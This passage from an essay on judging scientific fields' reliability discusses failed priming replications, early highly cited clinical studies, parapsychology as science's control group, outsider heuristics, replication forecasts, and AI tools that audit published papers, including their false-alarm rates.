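A critic can make a category look bad by excluding its successes, which is the reverse of the "no true Scotsman" move, where a defender makes a discipline look good by excluding its failures. Some researchers have tried the label "behavioural priming" instead, but Sherman and Rivers object that pressing a button is behaviour too.

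Sherman and Rivers suggest drawing the boundary by experimental design. In the priming experiments that replicate well, each person usually sees every kind of prime over hundreds of trials, so researchers can compare each person's responses to different primes. In those that fail to replicate, each person sees only one kind, and differences between people can easily hide a small effect. All 29 priming effects in Kahneman's chapter came from experiments of the second type. To show how much the design matters, Sherman and Rivers calculated how many people four reliable tasks would each need for 80% power.

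| Task | People needed if everyone sees every prime | People needed if each person sees one |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising words | 17 | 602 |
| Naming ink colours | 21 | 404 |
| Telling guns from tools | 67 | 102 |
| Judging faces as threatening | 74 | 792 |

The original walking experiments had about 15 people in each group. Sherman and Rivers calculate that even if the effect were as large as those in their four tasks, which they consider very optimistic, a study would need at least 388 people, and one with 30 would have only about a 12% chance of detecting it. They accept that this does not show the failed findings were right, and that the effect of romantic thoughts on spending was most likely a false positive.

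Their boundary is a good one, because anyone can apply it by reading a methods section, and it explains why the original findings were unreliable. But it includes a vast number of psychology experiments that have nothing to do with priming. Sherman and Rivers themselves say that researchers throughout psychology paid too little attention to statistical power. This is a fair defence of priming researchers against the charge of unusual carelessness, but it undermines any attempt to blame psychology's failures on them. The habit of publishing mainly positive results was also widespread.

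The rest of social psychology does not clearly do better either. Even if 11 of the 55 social psychology findings in the 2015 project had been priming studies and all 11 had failed to replicate, only 32% of the others would have replicated, well below the rate for cognitive psychology.

Social priming, unlike candidate-gene research, cannot be separated from the rest of its subfield, because the only distinction that explains the failures also divides work across much of psychology. Readers still have good reason to distrust these particular priming findings, and similar ones that no independent researcher has repeated.

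### Early, highly cited clinical studies

Ruhmkorff improves the pessimistic induction by narrowing its reference class to highly cited clinical studies that use modern methods and are among the first to address their question. The data come from Ioannidis's collection of famous medical papers, where later research contradicted or substantially weakened 14 of the 34 claims that had been checked (41%).

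1. In the sample, 41% of the claims that later studies tested turned out to conflict with those studies.
2. So about 41% of the claims in similar studies will probably do the same.
3. A conflict with later studies is a reason to have less confidence in a claim.
4. So people should have less confidence in the claims of early, highly cited clinical studies, even before anyone retests them.

This narrower argument avoids several problems with the argument about all of science. Researchers can count papers, whereas nobody agrees on how to count theories. Citations give a rough measure of how widely other scientists accepted a claim. The studies appeared between 1990 and 2003, when methods did not change drastically, so the older ones are a reasonable guide to the newer ones. Because the argument covers only first answers to a question, it does not have to treat successive rival theories as independent.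 Ioannidis also identified likely causes of the errors, such as small samples, which is a reason to expect the same errors in other studies with the same weaknesses.

The 41% is a rough figure. With only 34 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 58%. If the 11 unchecked claims were all correct, the rate would fall to 31%, and Ruhmkorff notes that researchers sometimes don't retest a study because they consider it definitive. Whether a claim counts as a failure can also depend on the order of the studies. If one study found that a drug cut cholesterol by 65% and the next found a cut of 10%, the 65% claim would count as refuted. If the 10% study had come first, its claim would count as confirmed.

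Another objection is that Ioannidis's own study was small and not randomised, so the argument might undermine itself. Ruhmkorff answers that the study examined only a few variables, which made flukes less likely than in a search through hundreds of possible links. And even if the study did belong to the class of studies Ioannidis criticised, the results within that class would still conflict, which would be another reason to trust the class less.

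A narrow class makes the conclusion more believable but also limits it. Doubts about the first trial of a vitamin do not apply to the germ theory of disease, or to a treatment that has succeeded in twenty large trials. They also do not show that early, highly cited studies are a bad subfield within medicine, because the less cited papers that Ioannidis used for comparison did not do clearly better, with a rate of 33% by the same count. The class is useful for deciding how far to trust a new study, but medical researchers could not use it to explain away their errors.

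Ruhmkorff argues that a pessimist cannot repeat the exercise in one field after another until there is nothing left to trust. Most scientific methods are no use for checking the reliability of science. A chemist cannot use a spectrometer to find out how many chemistry papers are wrong. That requires statistics or historical research, and the verdict on chemistry is only as good as those methods. The pessimist therefore has to go on trusting them, along with other research that uses them in similar ways.

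This rules out distrusting all of science, but a critic who trusted statistics could still distrust most of it. The evidence for doing so is missing, because few fields have been systematically checked in this way, and people may have started with the ones they already suspected. In that case, counting the bad verdicts would have the same selection bias as listing famous failures.

Ruhmkorff expects careful critics to keep narrowing the classes of studies they judge as they learn which features of studies lead to errors. He quotes Goodman and Greenland, who recommended judging medical research "at the level of the field, disease, mechanism, or question". That is good advice as long as each class still contains enough retests to judge its reliability by.

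### When the failure belongs to the discipline

An unreliable subfield can pass all five tests and still be too big to count as an exception. If it accounts for most of a discipline's papers, the discipline's typical finding is unreliable, however good the rest may be. Anyone who wants to defend the rest should name it separately and show its own track record.

A small subfield can do as much damage if others rely on it. Suppose 5% of a discipline's papers come from specialists who design questionnaires, and 40% of the other papers use one of theirs. If those questionnaires measure the wrong thing, the fault affects about 43% of the discipline's papers. We can judge how much depends on a subfield by imagining its results deleted and seeing which other results we would have to discard. Deleting every candidate-gene paper on depression would not affect the genome-wide results, because the researchers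 who found them never assumed that the candidate genes were right.

Responsibility is a separate question from reliability. A discipline's members run its journals, hire its researchers and write its textbooks, so they share the blame for what they approve, even if their own work is sound. How much they share depends on what they could have known. Border and colleagues think the candidate genes were defensible choices in the 1990s and early 2000s, given what people then understood. The continued interest in them is harder to defend, because it had not declined by 2016 even though critics had argued for years that the findings were spurious. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, was still assessing claims that exercise changes the effects of single candidate genes, though it considers large effects unlikely. Psychiatric researchers can be proud of the genome-wide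 studies, but they still owe an explanation for taking so long to drop the older approach.

In a letter to priming researchers, Kahneman told them that they were responsible for removing the doubts about their field. But he also mentioned the much larger group of colleagues who had accepted the surprising results as facts. Those colleagues included reviewers, editors and Kahneman himself, whose book had brought the findings to the public. They did more than the experimenters to spread the errors, though they had less to do with causing them.

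Blame can also spread too widely. Sherman and Rivers think the letter did more harm than any failed replication because it cast suspicion on all social psychologists, including many who had long doubted the priming results. It also encouraged people to confuse unreliable findings with fraud. Researchers who distrusted priming and never relied on it don't deserve to lose jobs over it.

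## How a generally sound field differs from one with isolated successes

A field with nothing to discover can still produce a list of successes. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, all of them false, at the usual 5% significance level. About 50 tests will give significant results by chance, about 25 of them in the predicted direction. If journals publish only those 25, the field's ideas will seem to work every time. Exact retests would expose most of these false positives, because each has only a 2.5% chance of another significant result in the predicted direction. On average, about 0.6 of the 25 would succeed again.

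Even so, there is a 47% chance that at least one will pass, and the field's defenders could call it a replicated finding. A field that tested 10,000 false hypotheses would produce about six such findings. The newspaper reader who knows of five failed psychology findings could then meet someone who can cite six replicated successes from a field whose hypotheses were all false.

A second round of retests would probably remove all six, but only because they were flukes. If a flaw in the experiment produced a result, as with the compound that glowed by itself, every retest with the same flaw can reproduce it.

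### The control group for science

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers ("psi") such as sensing the future or reading minds, has many positive studies but no established effect. Bem's 2011 experiments on precognition belong to this field, although Bem was a social psychologist. Allan Crossman's essay *Parapsychology* called the field the control group for science, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander developed the idea in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014).

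In a drug trial, some patients recover on a placebo, so recoveries are evidence that the drug works only if they are more common among patients who take it. Similarly, to judge a field's positive results, we need to know how many researchers would get if the effect they studied did not exist. If psi is not real, parapsychology is an accidental example of such research, which nobody could set up on purpose because it would mean convincing a community of scientists to spend decades on an imaginary effect. Alexander thinks parapsychologists get positive results about as easily as other scientists. If he is right, positive results alone cannot show that a field has found anything.

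In 2014 Bem and three colleagues answered their critics with a meta-analysis of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. Chance alone would produce a combined result this strong less than once in eight billion tries. By one calculation, it would take 559 unseen studies with no effect to make the average effect negligible. Alexander listed ten common demands for better research, including large samples, replications and checks for publication bias. He judged that Bem had met all but two, because Bem had not relied on preregistered studies and the effect was small.

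Alexander still thinks Bem is wrong, because most of these demands only prevent researchers from mistaking chance for an effect. They do little about a badly designed experiment, and a larger sample gives its false result more statistical support.

More studies of the same kind would not settle whether psi exists, as a dispute over probabilities shows. Earlier critics had put the odds against psi at 10²⁰ to 1. Bem's team calculated that their data were about 10⁹ times more likely if psi exists than if it doesn't, and concluded that the critics should lower their odds to 10¹¹ to 1. Alexander thought the critics' starting odds were absurdly confident, but he also objected to Bem's calculation. By the same reasoning, a second batch of similar studies would lower the odds to 100 to 1, and a third would make them ten million to 1 in favour of psi, even though researchers had only repeated the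 same procedures.

The calculation goes wrong because it compares psi only with chance. Suppose a reader initially thinks a shared flaw in the experiments is a million times more likely than psi. If the flaw would produce the same data as psi, it will still be a million times more likely after 90 experiments or 9,000. The reader needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

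Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, and Schlitz, a believer, tried something close to this. Both had tested whether people's skin shows signs of anxiety when somebody stares at them through a video link. Schlitz's experiments had consistently found an effect and Wiseman's had not. They agreed on every detail of a joint experiment in one laboratory, and each ran a randomly assigned half of the sessions. Again, only Schlitz's sessions showed an effect.

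One such result could be luck. Alexander mentions a list of ten similar studies, but warns that a sceptic and a believer who got the same result might not have bothered to publish it. If the pattern is real, though, the results depend on who runs the experiment, and a meta-analysis of studies run mostly by believers would be misleading.

Alexander also looked through Bem's 90 studies for exact replications that had passed peer review, and found seven. Three had clearly positive effects, two had effects close to zero, and two had clearly negative effects. The unweighted average effect was 0.03 standard deviations. One study that Bem's team counted as an exact replication was from 2004, seven years before Bem's paper.

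### The parapsychologists' defence

Parapsychologists complain, with some justification, that other scientists ignore their results even though they follow the usual rules. Alexander says that hardly any existing study could survive as much criticism as he directed at Bem's. He also found that parapsychologists had a registry for planning trials in advance, and was embarrassed that his own field seemed to be behind them. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie later presented a newer study of psychic powers as a model for all of science, in *Psychic pornography experiments can teach scientists a thing or two*.

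Small effects can be real and important. Aspirin's effect on the risk of heart attacks is smaller than the one Bem reported for psi. But minor flaws in an experiment can more easily produce a false small effect than a false large one, so establishing a small effect takes better experiments. Large medical trials provided that evidence for aspirin.

Their most interesting objection is that the control-group argument is circular because it assumes that psi does not exist. Scientists usually find out whether something exists by running experiments, and these experiments came out positive. *Parapsychology* itself reports another criticism, that some phenomena once classed as parapsychology have turned out to be real.

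I think the argument still holds if stated as a choice. Either psi exists, or researchers using standard methods can fill a literature with positive results when there is nothing to find. People who reject the first option have to accept the second, and should then require more than many significant studies before trusting another field. The experiments don't settle which option is right. Some parapsychologists explain why believers and sceptics get different results by saying that a sceptic's presence suppresses psi. That explanation fits both a believer's positive result and a sceptic's negative one, so neither can count against it.

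### What holds across a sound field's ordinary work

In a generally sound field, the ordinary results are mostly reliable, not just the famous ones. Outsiders can see four features that help produce this reliability.

In a generally sound field, independent groups agree with each other, including groups that would have preferred another answer. Agreement among people who share a belief is weaker evidence. Alexander notes that some thirty meta-analyses of psychotherapy research have found that studies tend to favour the researcher's preferred therapy, with an average effect of 0.54 standard deviations. He suggests paying most attention when researchers discover something they did not believe in.

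In a generally sound field, later work depends on earlier results and would fail if they were wrong. If each project that uses a false result has a 10% chance of exposing the error, the chance that the error goes undetected after 50 projects is only about 0.5%. But if later papers merely cite the result, even thousands of them may not expose the error, as happened with the claim about stress and the serotonin gene.

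Researchers in a sound field also make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, and somebody checks them. Geneticists, for example, calculated how many links between gene variants and disease should replicate, and almost exactly that many did. When a check fails, researchers drop the result instead of adding conditions to save it.

A sound field can still contain many errors. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a study in which Tim Gehrunger and colleagues used the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 recent mathematics papers, most of which no journal had yet reviewed. The model flagged major errors (ones that required reworking a central claim) in about 6% of the papers and easily repaired errors in another 30%. Among the 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate of major errors was only 1.5%, probably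 in part because authors had begun running the same kind of check before posting.

These errors do little damage among specialists, who can check a proof before they build on it, but outsiders are worse off. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) explains that mathematicians rarely correct mistakes in public, so the paper stays unchanged while the correction circulates among people who know the subject. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and the mistakes in all five turned out to be real.

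A field with one robust result among many weak ones is much less reliable than a generally sound field. DRD2 could be counted as a success for candidate-gene research on depression, since it is the one gene on the old list that newer evidence supports. But the studies that had promoted DRD2 were as small as the rest, and readers of that literature could not have known which gene to pick. The new evidence is a good reason to believe the result about DRD2, but it gives almost no reason to believe the old claims about the other genes.

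Researchers in a sound field may also be unable to answer important questions. Historical linguists have worked out many of the world's language families, but they have no reliable way to date the older branches without written records. Papers that claim to do so sometimes appear in prestigious journals outside linguistics. Historical linguists reject these bad answers even though the question is fascinating, which is a reason to trust the field's accepted results.

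### Shortcuts for outsiders

The linguistics example comes from *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream* (Vladimir_M, 2011), a blog post that proposes two shortcuts for people who cannot follow a field's arguments. The first is to ask whether the field still has problems that are both interesting and solvable. If it does, capable people can make a career from honest work. If it doesn't, they are unlikely to admit it and change jobs, and will probably produce work that only looks like progress.

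The other shortcut is to ask whether anyone has an ideological or financial stake in the answers. Vladimir_M considers such interests the more serious problem. A field that has run out of solvable problems may exaggerate its progress but usually keeps a sound core, whereas an ideological field may have no sound core at all.

He thinks macroeconomics fails both tests. Nutrition mainly fails the test of having solvable problems, because researchers can hardly ever separate the effects of diet from everything else in people's lives, and he expects its average paper to be worthless. He sees strong ideological pressure in climate science but is unsure whether its main questions are solvable, so he would not dismiss its critics out of hand.

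A reader who had also started out as a sceptic objected to the climate verdict. This reader, who had a background in physics, had looked into several popular arguments against the mainstream view, such as the claim that natural causes explain recent warming, and found the climate scientists right every time. Vladimir_M conceded that he should have argued the point better, but maintained that many papers blame climate change for other problems on thin evidence. Both could be right, since the physics of warming and speculative studies of its side effects are different subfields. Vladimir_M's test doesn't distinguish them because the same ideological pressure affects both.

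It is hard to know how well either shortcut works, because checking them would require a list of fields whose reliability someone had measured another way. Without one, people can only compare the verdicts with their own opinions, and Vladimir_M's readers disagreed with some of his verdicts.

In depression research, candidate-gene and genome-wide researchers studied the same illness under similar ideological and financial pressures, so judging them by those pressures would give both the same verdict. Judging them by whether their problems looked solvable might even have favoured the candidate-gene studies, because any team with a few hundred patients could test an interesting gene and publish the result. But these studies could not show whether the gene affected depression. An outsider would have needed to know how small the genetic effects were to see this, and the researchers themselves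 had got that wrong.

Ideological charge alone is also a poor guide to a field's reliability. Evolutionary biology and vaccine research are obvious candidates for charged fields with reliably sound scholarship, though Vladimir_M could not think of any. People with strong interests on both sides may check each other's work more carefully than anyone checks work on a dull topic.

*Some heuristics I use for deciding how much I trust scientific results*, an economist's 2024 blog post, gives a longer list of heuristics but says that its author has not tested any of them. It favours experiments over observational data, results supported by several methods, and studies with enough statistical power. Its most useful suggestion is to look for practitioners who would notice an error and suffer from it. For example, governments and companies earn billions from auctions designed with economic theory,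 and companies revise the designs regularly, so bad theory would probably lose them money.

Frequent use is good evidence that something works only if the people using it can see when it fails. It is therefore good evidence for an auction design but much weaker evidence for a preventive drug. Doctors prescribed hormone therapy to large numbers of women, and a mistake about its effect on heart disease mattered a great deal. But a doctor can't notice a moderate rise in coronary events among a few dozen patients, most of whom would never have had one. Detecting the rise took a large randomised trial.

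### Experts who chose their field

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* describes the difficulty with asking experts instead of relying on shortcuts. People who doubt string theory are unlikely to become string theorists, so the best-informed opinions about it come from people who already found it promising. In one survey of philosophers, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents.

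Selection alone could explain this gap only if theists were about 12 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in religion. That is possible, since believers have a much better reason to spend a career on the subject. But some philosophers may have found the arguments convincing once they studied them, and the survey does not separate them from those who already believed. A survey that asked people for their views before and after they specialised would be more helpful.

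*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* points out that this selection occurs even if everyone is perfectly rational and starts with the same beliefs and values. Some students will happen to see the evidence for a theory first, and they will be more likely to continue in the field. Parapsychology has a similar problem, because believers are probably more willing to run the experiments. Even a meta-analysis that included every unpublished study would lack the ones that sceptics never ran.

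Critics select themselves too. Someone who has spent years attacking a field probably disliked it from the start, so replacing the experts with their opponents does not help much. People in neighbouring fields are often better judges, if they know the methods and don't depend on the conclusions. A statistician could have judged the sample sizes in candidate-gene studies without a stake in the serotonin gene.

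### Forecasts of replication

SCORE tested whether people could predict which findings would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that covered 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on the outcomes. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates, which the organisers combined.

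Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, the markets and the discussion groups would each rate the replicated one higher about 76% of the time. The markets classified 73% of claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%. The Center for Open Science announced higher figures, 76% and 78%, because it used each method's best result out of several ways of scoring. The organisers could check the forecasts against only 37 replications, so the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but people still seem to do better than chance.

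Machines did worse. The three systems in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* were designed to predict human experts' judgements. They matched those judgements modestly well but could not predict which claims would replicate.

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a competition to improve on this. It judged entries by their Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a team that forecast 50% every time would score 0.25.

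| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The improvement is large, although the results slightly overstate the teams' performance because the organisers counted only each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known. The claims in the last round came from a different project, on health behaviour. The models still ranked those claims fairly well by how likely they were to replicate, but their highest forecasts were much too optimistic. The Center suggests that the teams had got used to the earlier rounds, where the replication rate was about ten percentage points higher.

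A model trained on psychology may correctly rank the claims in an unfamiliar field from most to least likely to replicate but be wrong about how many will. To learn the field's overall replication rate, researchers have to retest some of its claims.

### Checks of whole journals and literatures

Checking a paper against its own data takes much less work than repeating the study. The Institute for Replication worked with a leading psychology journal to do this for 64 of its articles from 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 58.2% were fully reproducible when teams started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Much of the difference comes from missing material, since fewer than half of the articles shared all their raw data and fewer than half shared all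 the code for cleaning it.

The teams found at least one coding or reporting problem in about 63% of the articles. Most of these articles had only minor problems, but about a quarter of all the articles had one that could affect the estimates or their interpretation. Of the 50 articles that included a preregistered study, three-quarters of the total, 42 departed from the plan and 17 disclosed none of the changes. Outsiders who treat preregistration as a mark of quality should therefore check whether the authors followed the plan. Clear instructions for running the code were a better sign. Of the 16 articles that had them, 14 were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of the rest.

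These figures don't show how many of the findings are true. But a journal that invites outsiders to look for mistakes and lets them publish what they find does some of what a sound field requires.

AI systems now do this kind of checking for thousands of papers. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five top economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%. Some of these articles had discrepancies only in an appendix, so 78% is not the share with wrong conclusions. The workflow also tested 1,908 articles for sensitivity to small changes in the data. In about half of them, removing one unit, such as a single person or firm, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

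In December 2026, Google DeepMind published computer-checkable versions of about 28,000 papers, mostly recent ones in mathematics and computer science. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese press report, the AI model Gemini 4 translated the papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. It recorded a key statement as false as translated in 1,109 papers, about 4%. One paper on statistical learning had assumed that a quantity reaches its minimum, and Gemini 4 gave an example where the quantity approaches zero but never reaches it. Adding a condition repaired the paper's theorems.

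DeepMind warns that the 1,109 are not a count of wrong papers. Lean can confirm that a counterexample refutes the translated statement, but not that the translation matches what the author meant, so the error may be in the translation rather than the paper.

A recent audit of astrophysics wrongly treated AI flags as established errors. It looked at 50,000 papers, and its headline reported 872 "major errors". *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the audit only shallowly screened the 50,000 for problems such as plagiarism, and found very little. The 872 came from a closer look at 659 papers, 200 of them chosen because they were the most cited. When an astrophysicist examined a few of the claims, the first supposed error was a slightly generous description of a result that the paper's evidence supported. Durrett concludes that many of the reported errors were mistakes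 by the AI.

AI systems that check papers are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that one system caught 99% of the errors in a test on policy research by July 2026, up from about 30% for the best systems eighteen months earlier. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

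Litvak did not measure false alarms, which can matter more than missed errors when most papers are sound. Suppose 60 out of 1,000 papers have a major error, and a checker catches 99% of them but also flags 10% of the sound papers. It will flag about 59 bad papers and 94 sound ones, so only 39% of its flags will be right. If it flagged only 1% of sound papers, 86% would be right. Comparing fields by their AI-detected errors requires the false alarm rate in each field and the same definition of an error. The 78% from economics and the 4% from mathematics share neither a false alarm rate nor a definition.

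### How to judge an unfamiliar field

Outsiders can combine these kinds of evidence in a short procedure. They should consider direct evidence about results before impressions of the people who produced them.

1. Decide which field and what kind of claim you are judging before you look up any results.
2. Look for retests of findings that somebody selected by a rule. Note how many there were and what counted as success.
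3. If there are none, pick about ten ordinary papers by a rule of your own, such as the first ten in a standard journal from eight years ago. Find out whether independent groups got the same results and whether later work would have exposed an error.
4. Ask people in neighbouring fields who understand the methods.
5. Use ideology, money and similar signs to decide how carefully to check, and not as a verdict.
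6. Put a rough probability on the claim.

Suppose a news story reports that a genome-wide study has linked a new gene variant to depression. The right field for judging the study is genome-wide research on depression. "Genetics" would be too broad because it includes candidate-gene studies, which used a different method and mostly failed.

This field has a good set of retests, so the reader can skip the ten ordinary papers. In those retests, 87 of 102 variants linked to depression held up (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%). The lower rate for diseases in the British dataset is less relevant because those results had to meet a much stricter threshold.

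A statistician would probably ask how large the new study was and whether it included a replication. If it was small and had no replication, the 85% is too high, because the earlier variants came from very large samples. Vladimir_M lists behavioural genetics among the most ideologically charged fields, which is a good reason to read the paper's methods section before trusting the headline, but not to ignore 87 successful retests.

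If the study was large and used the usual strict threshold, the reader could give the link about an 80 or 85% chance of holding up. Even the strongest variants have tiny effects, though, so the link would still make little difference to any one person's risk.
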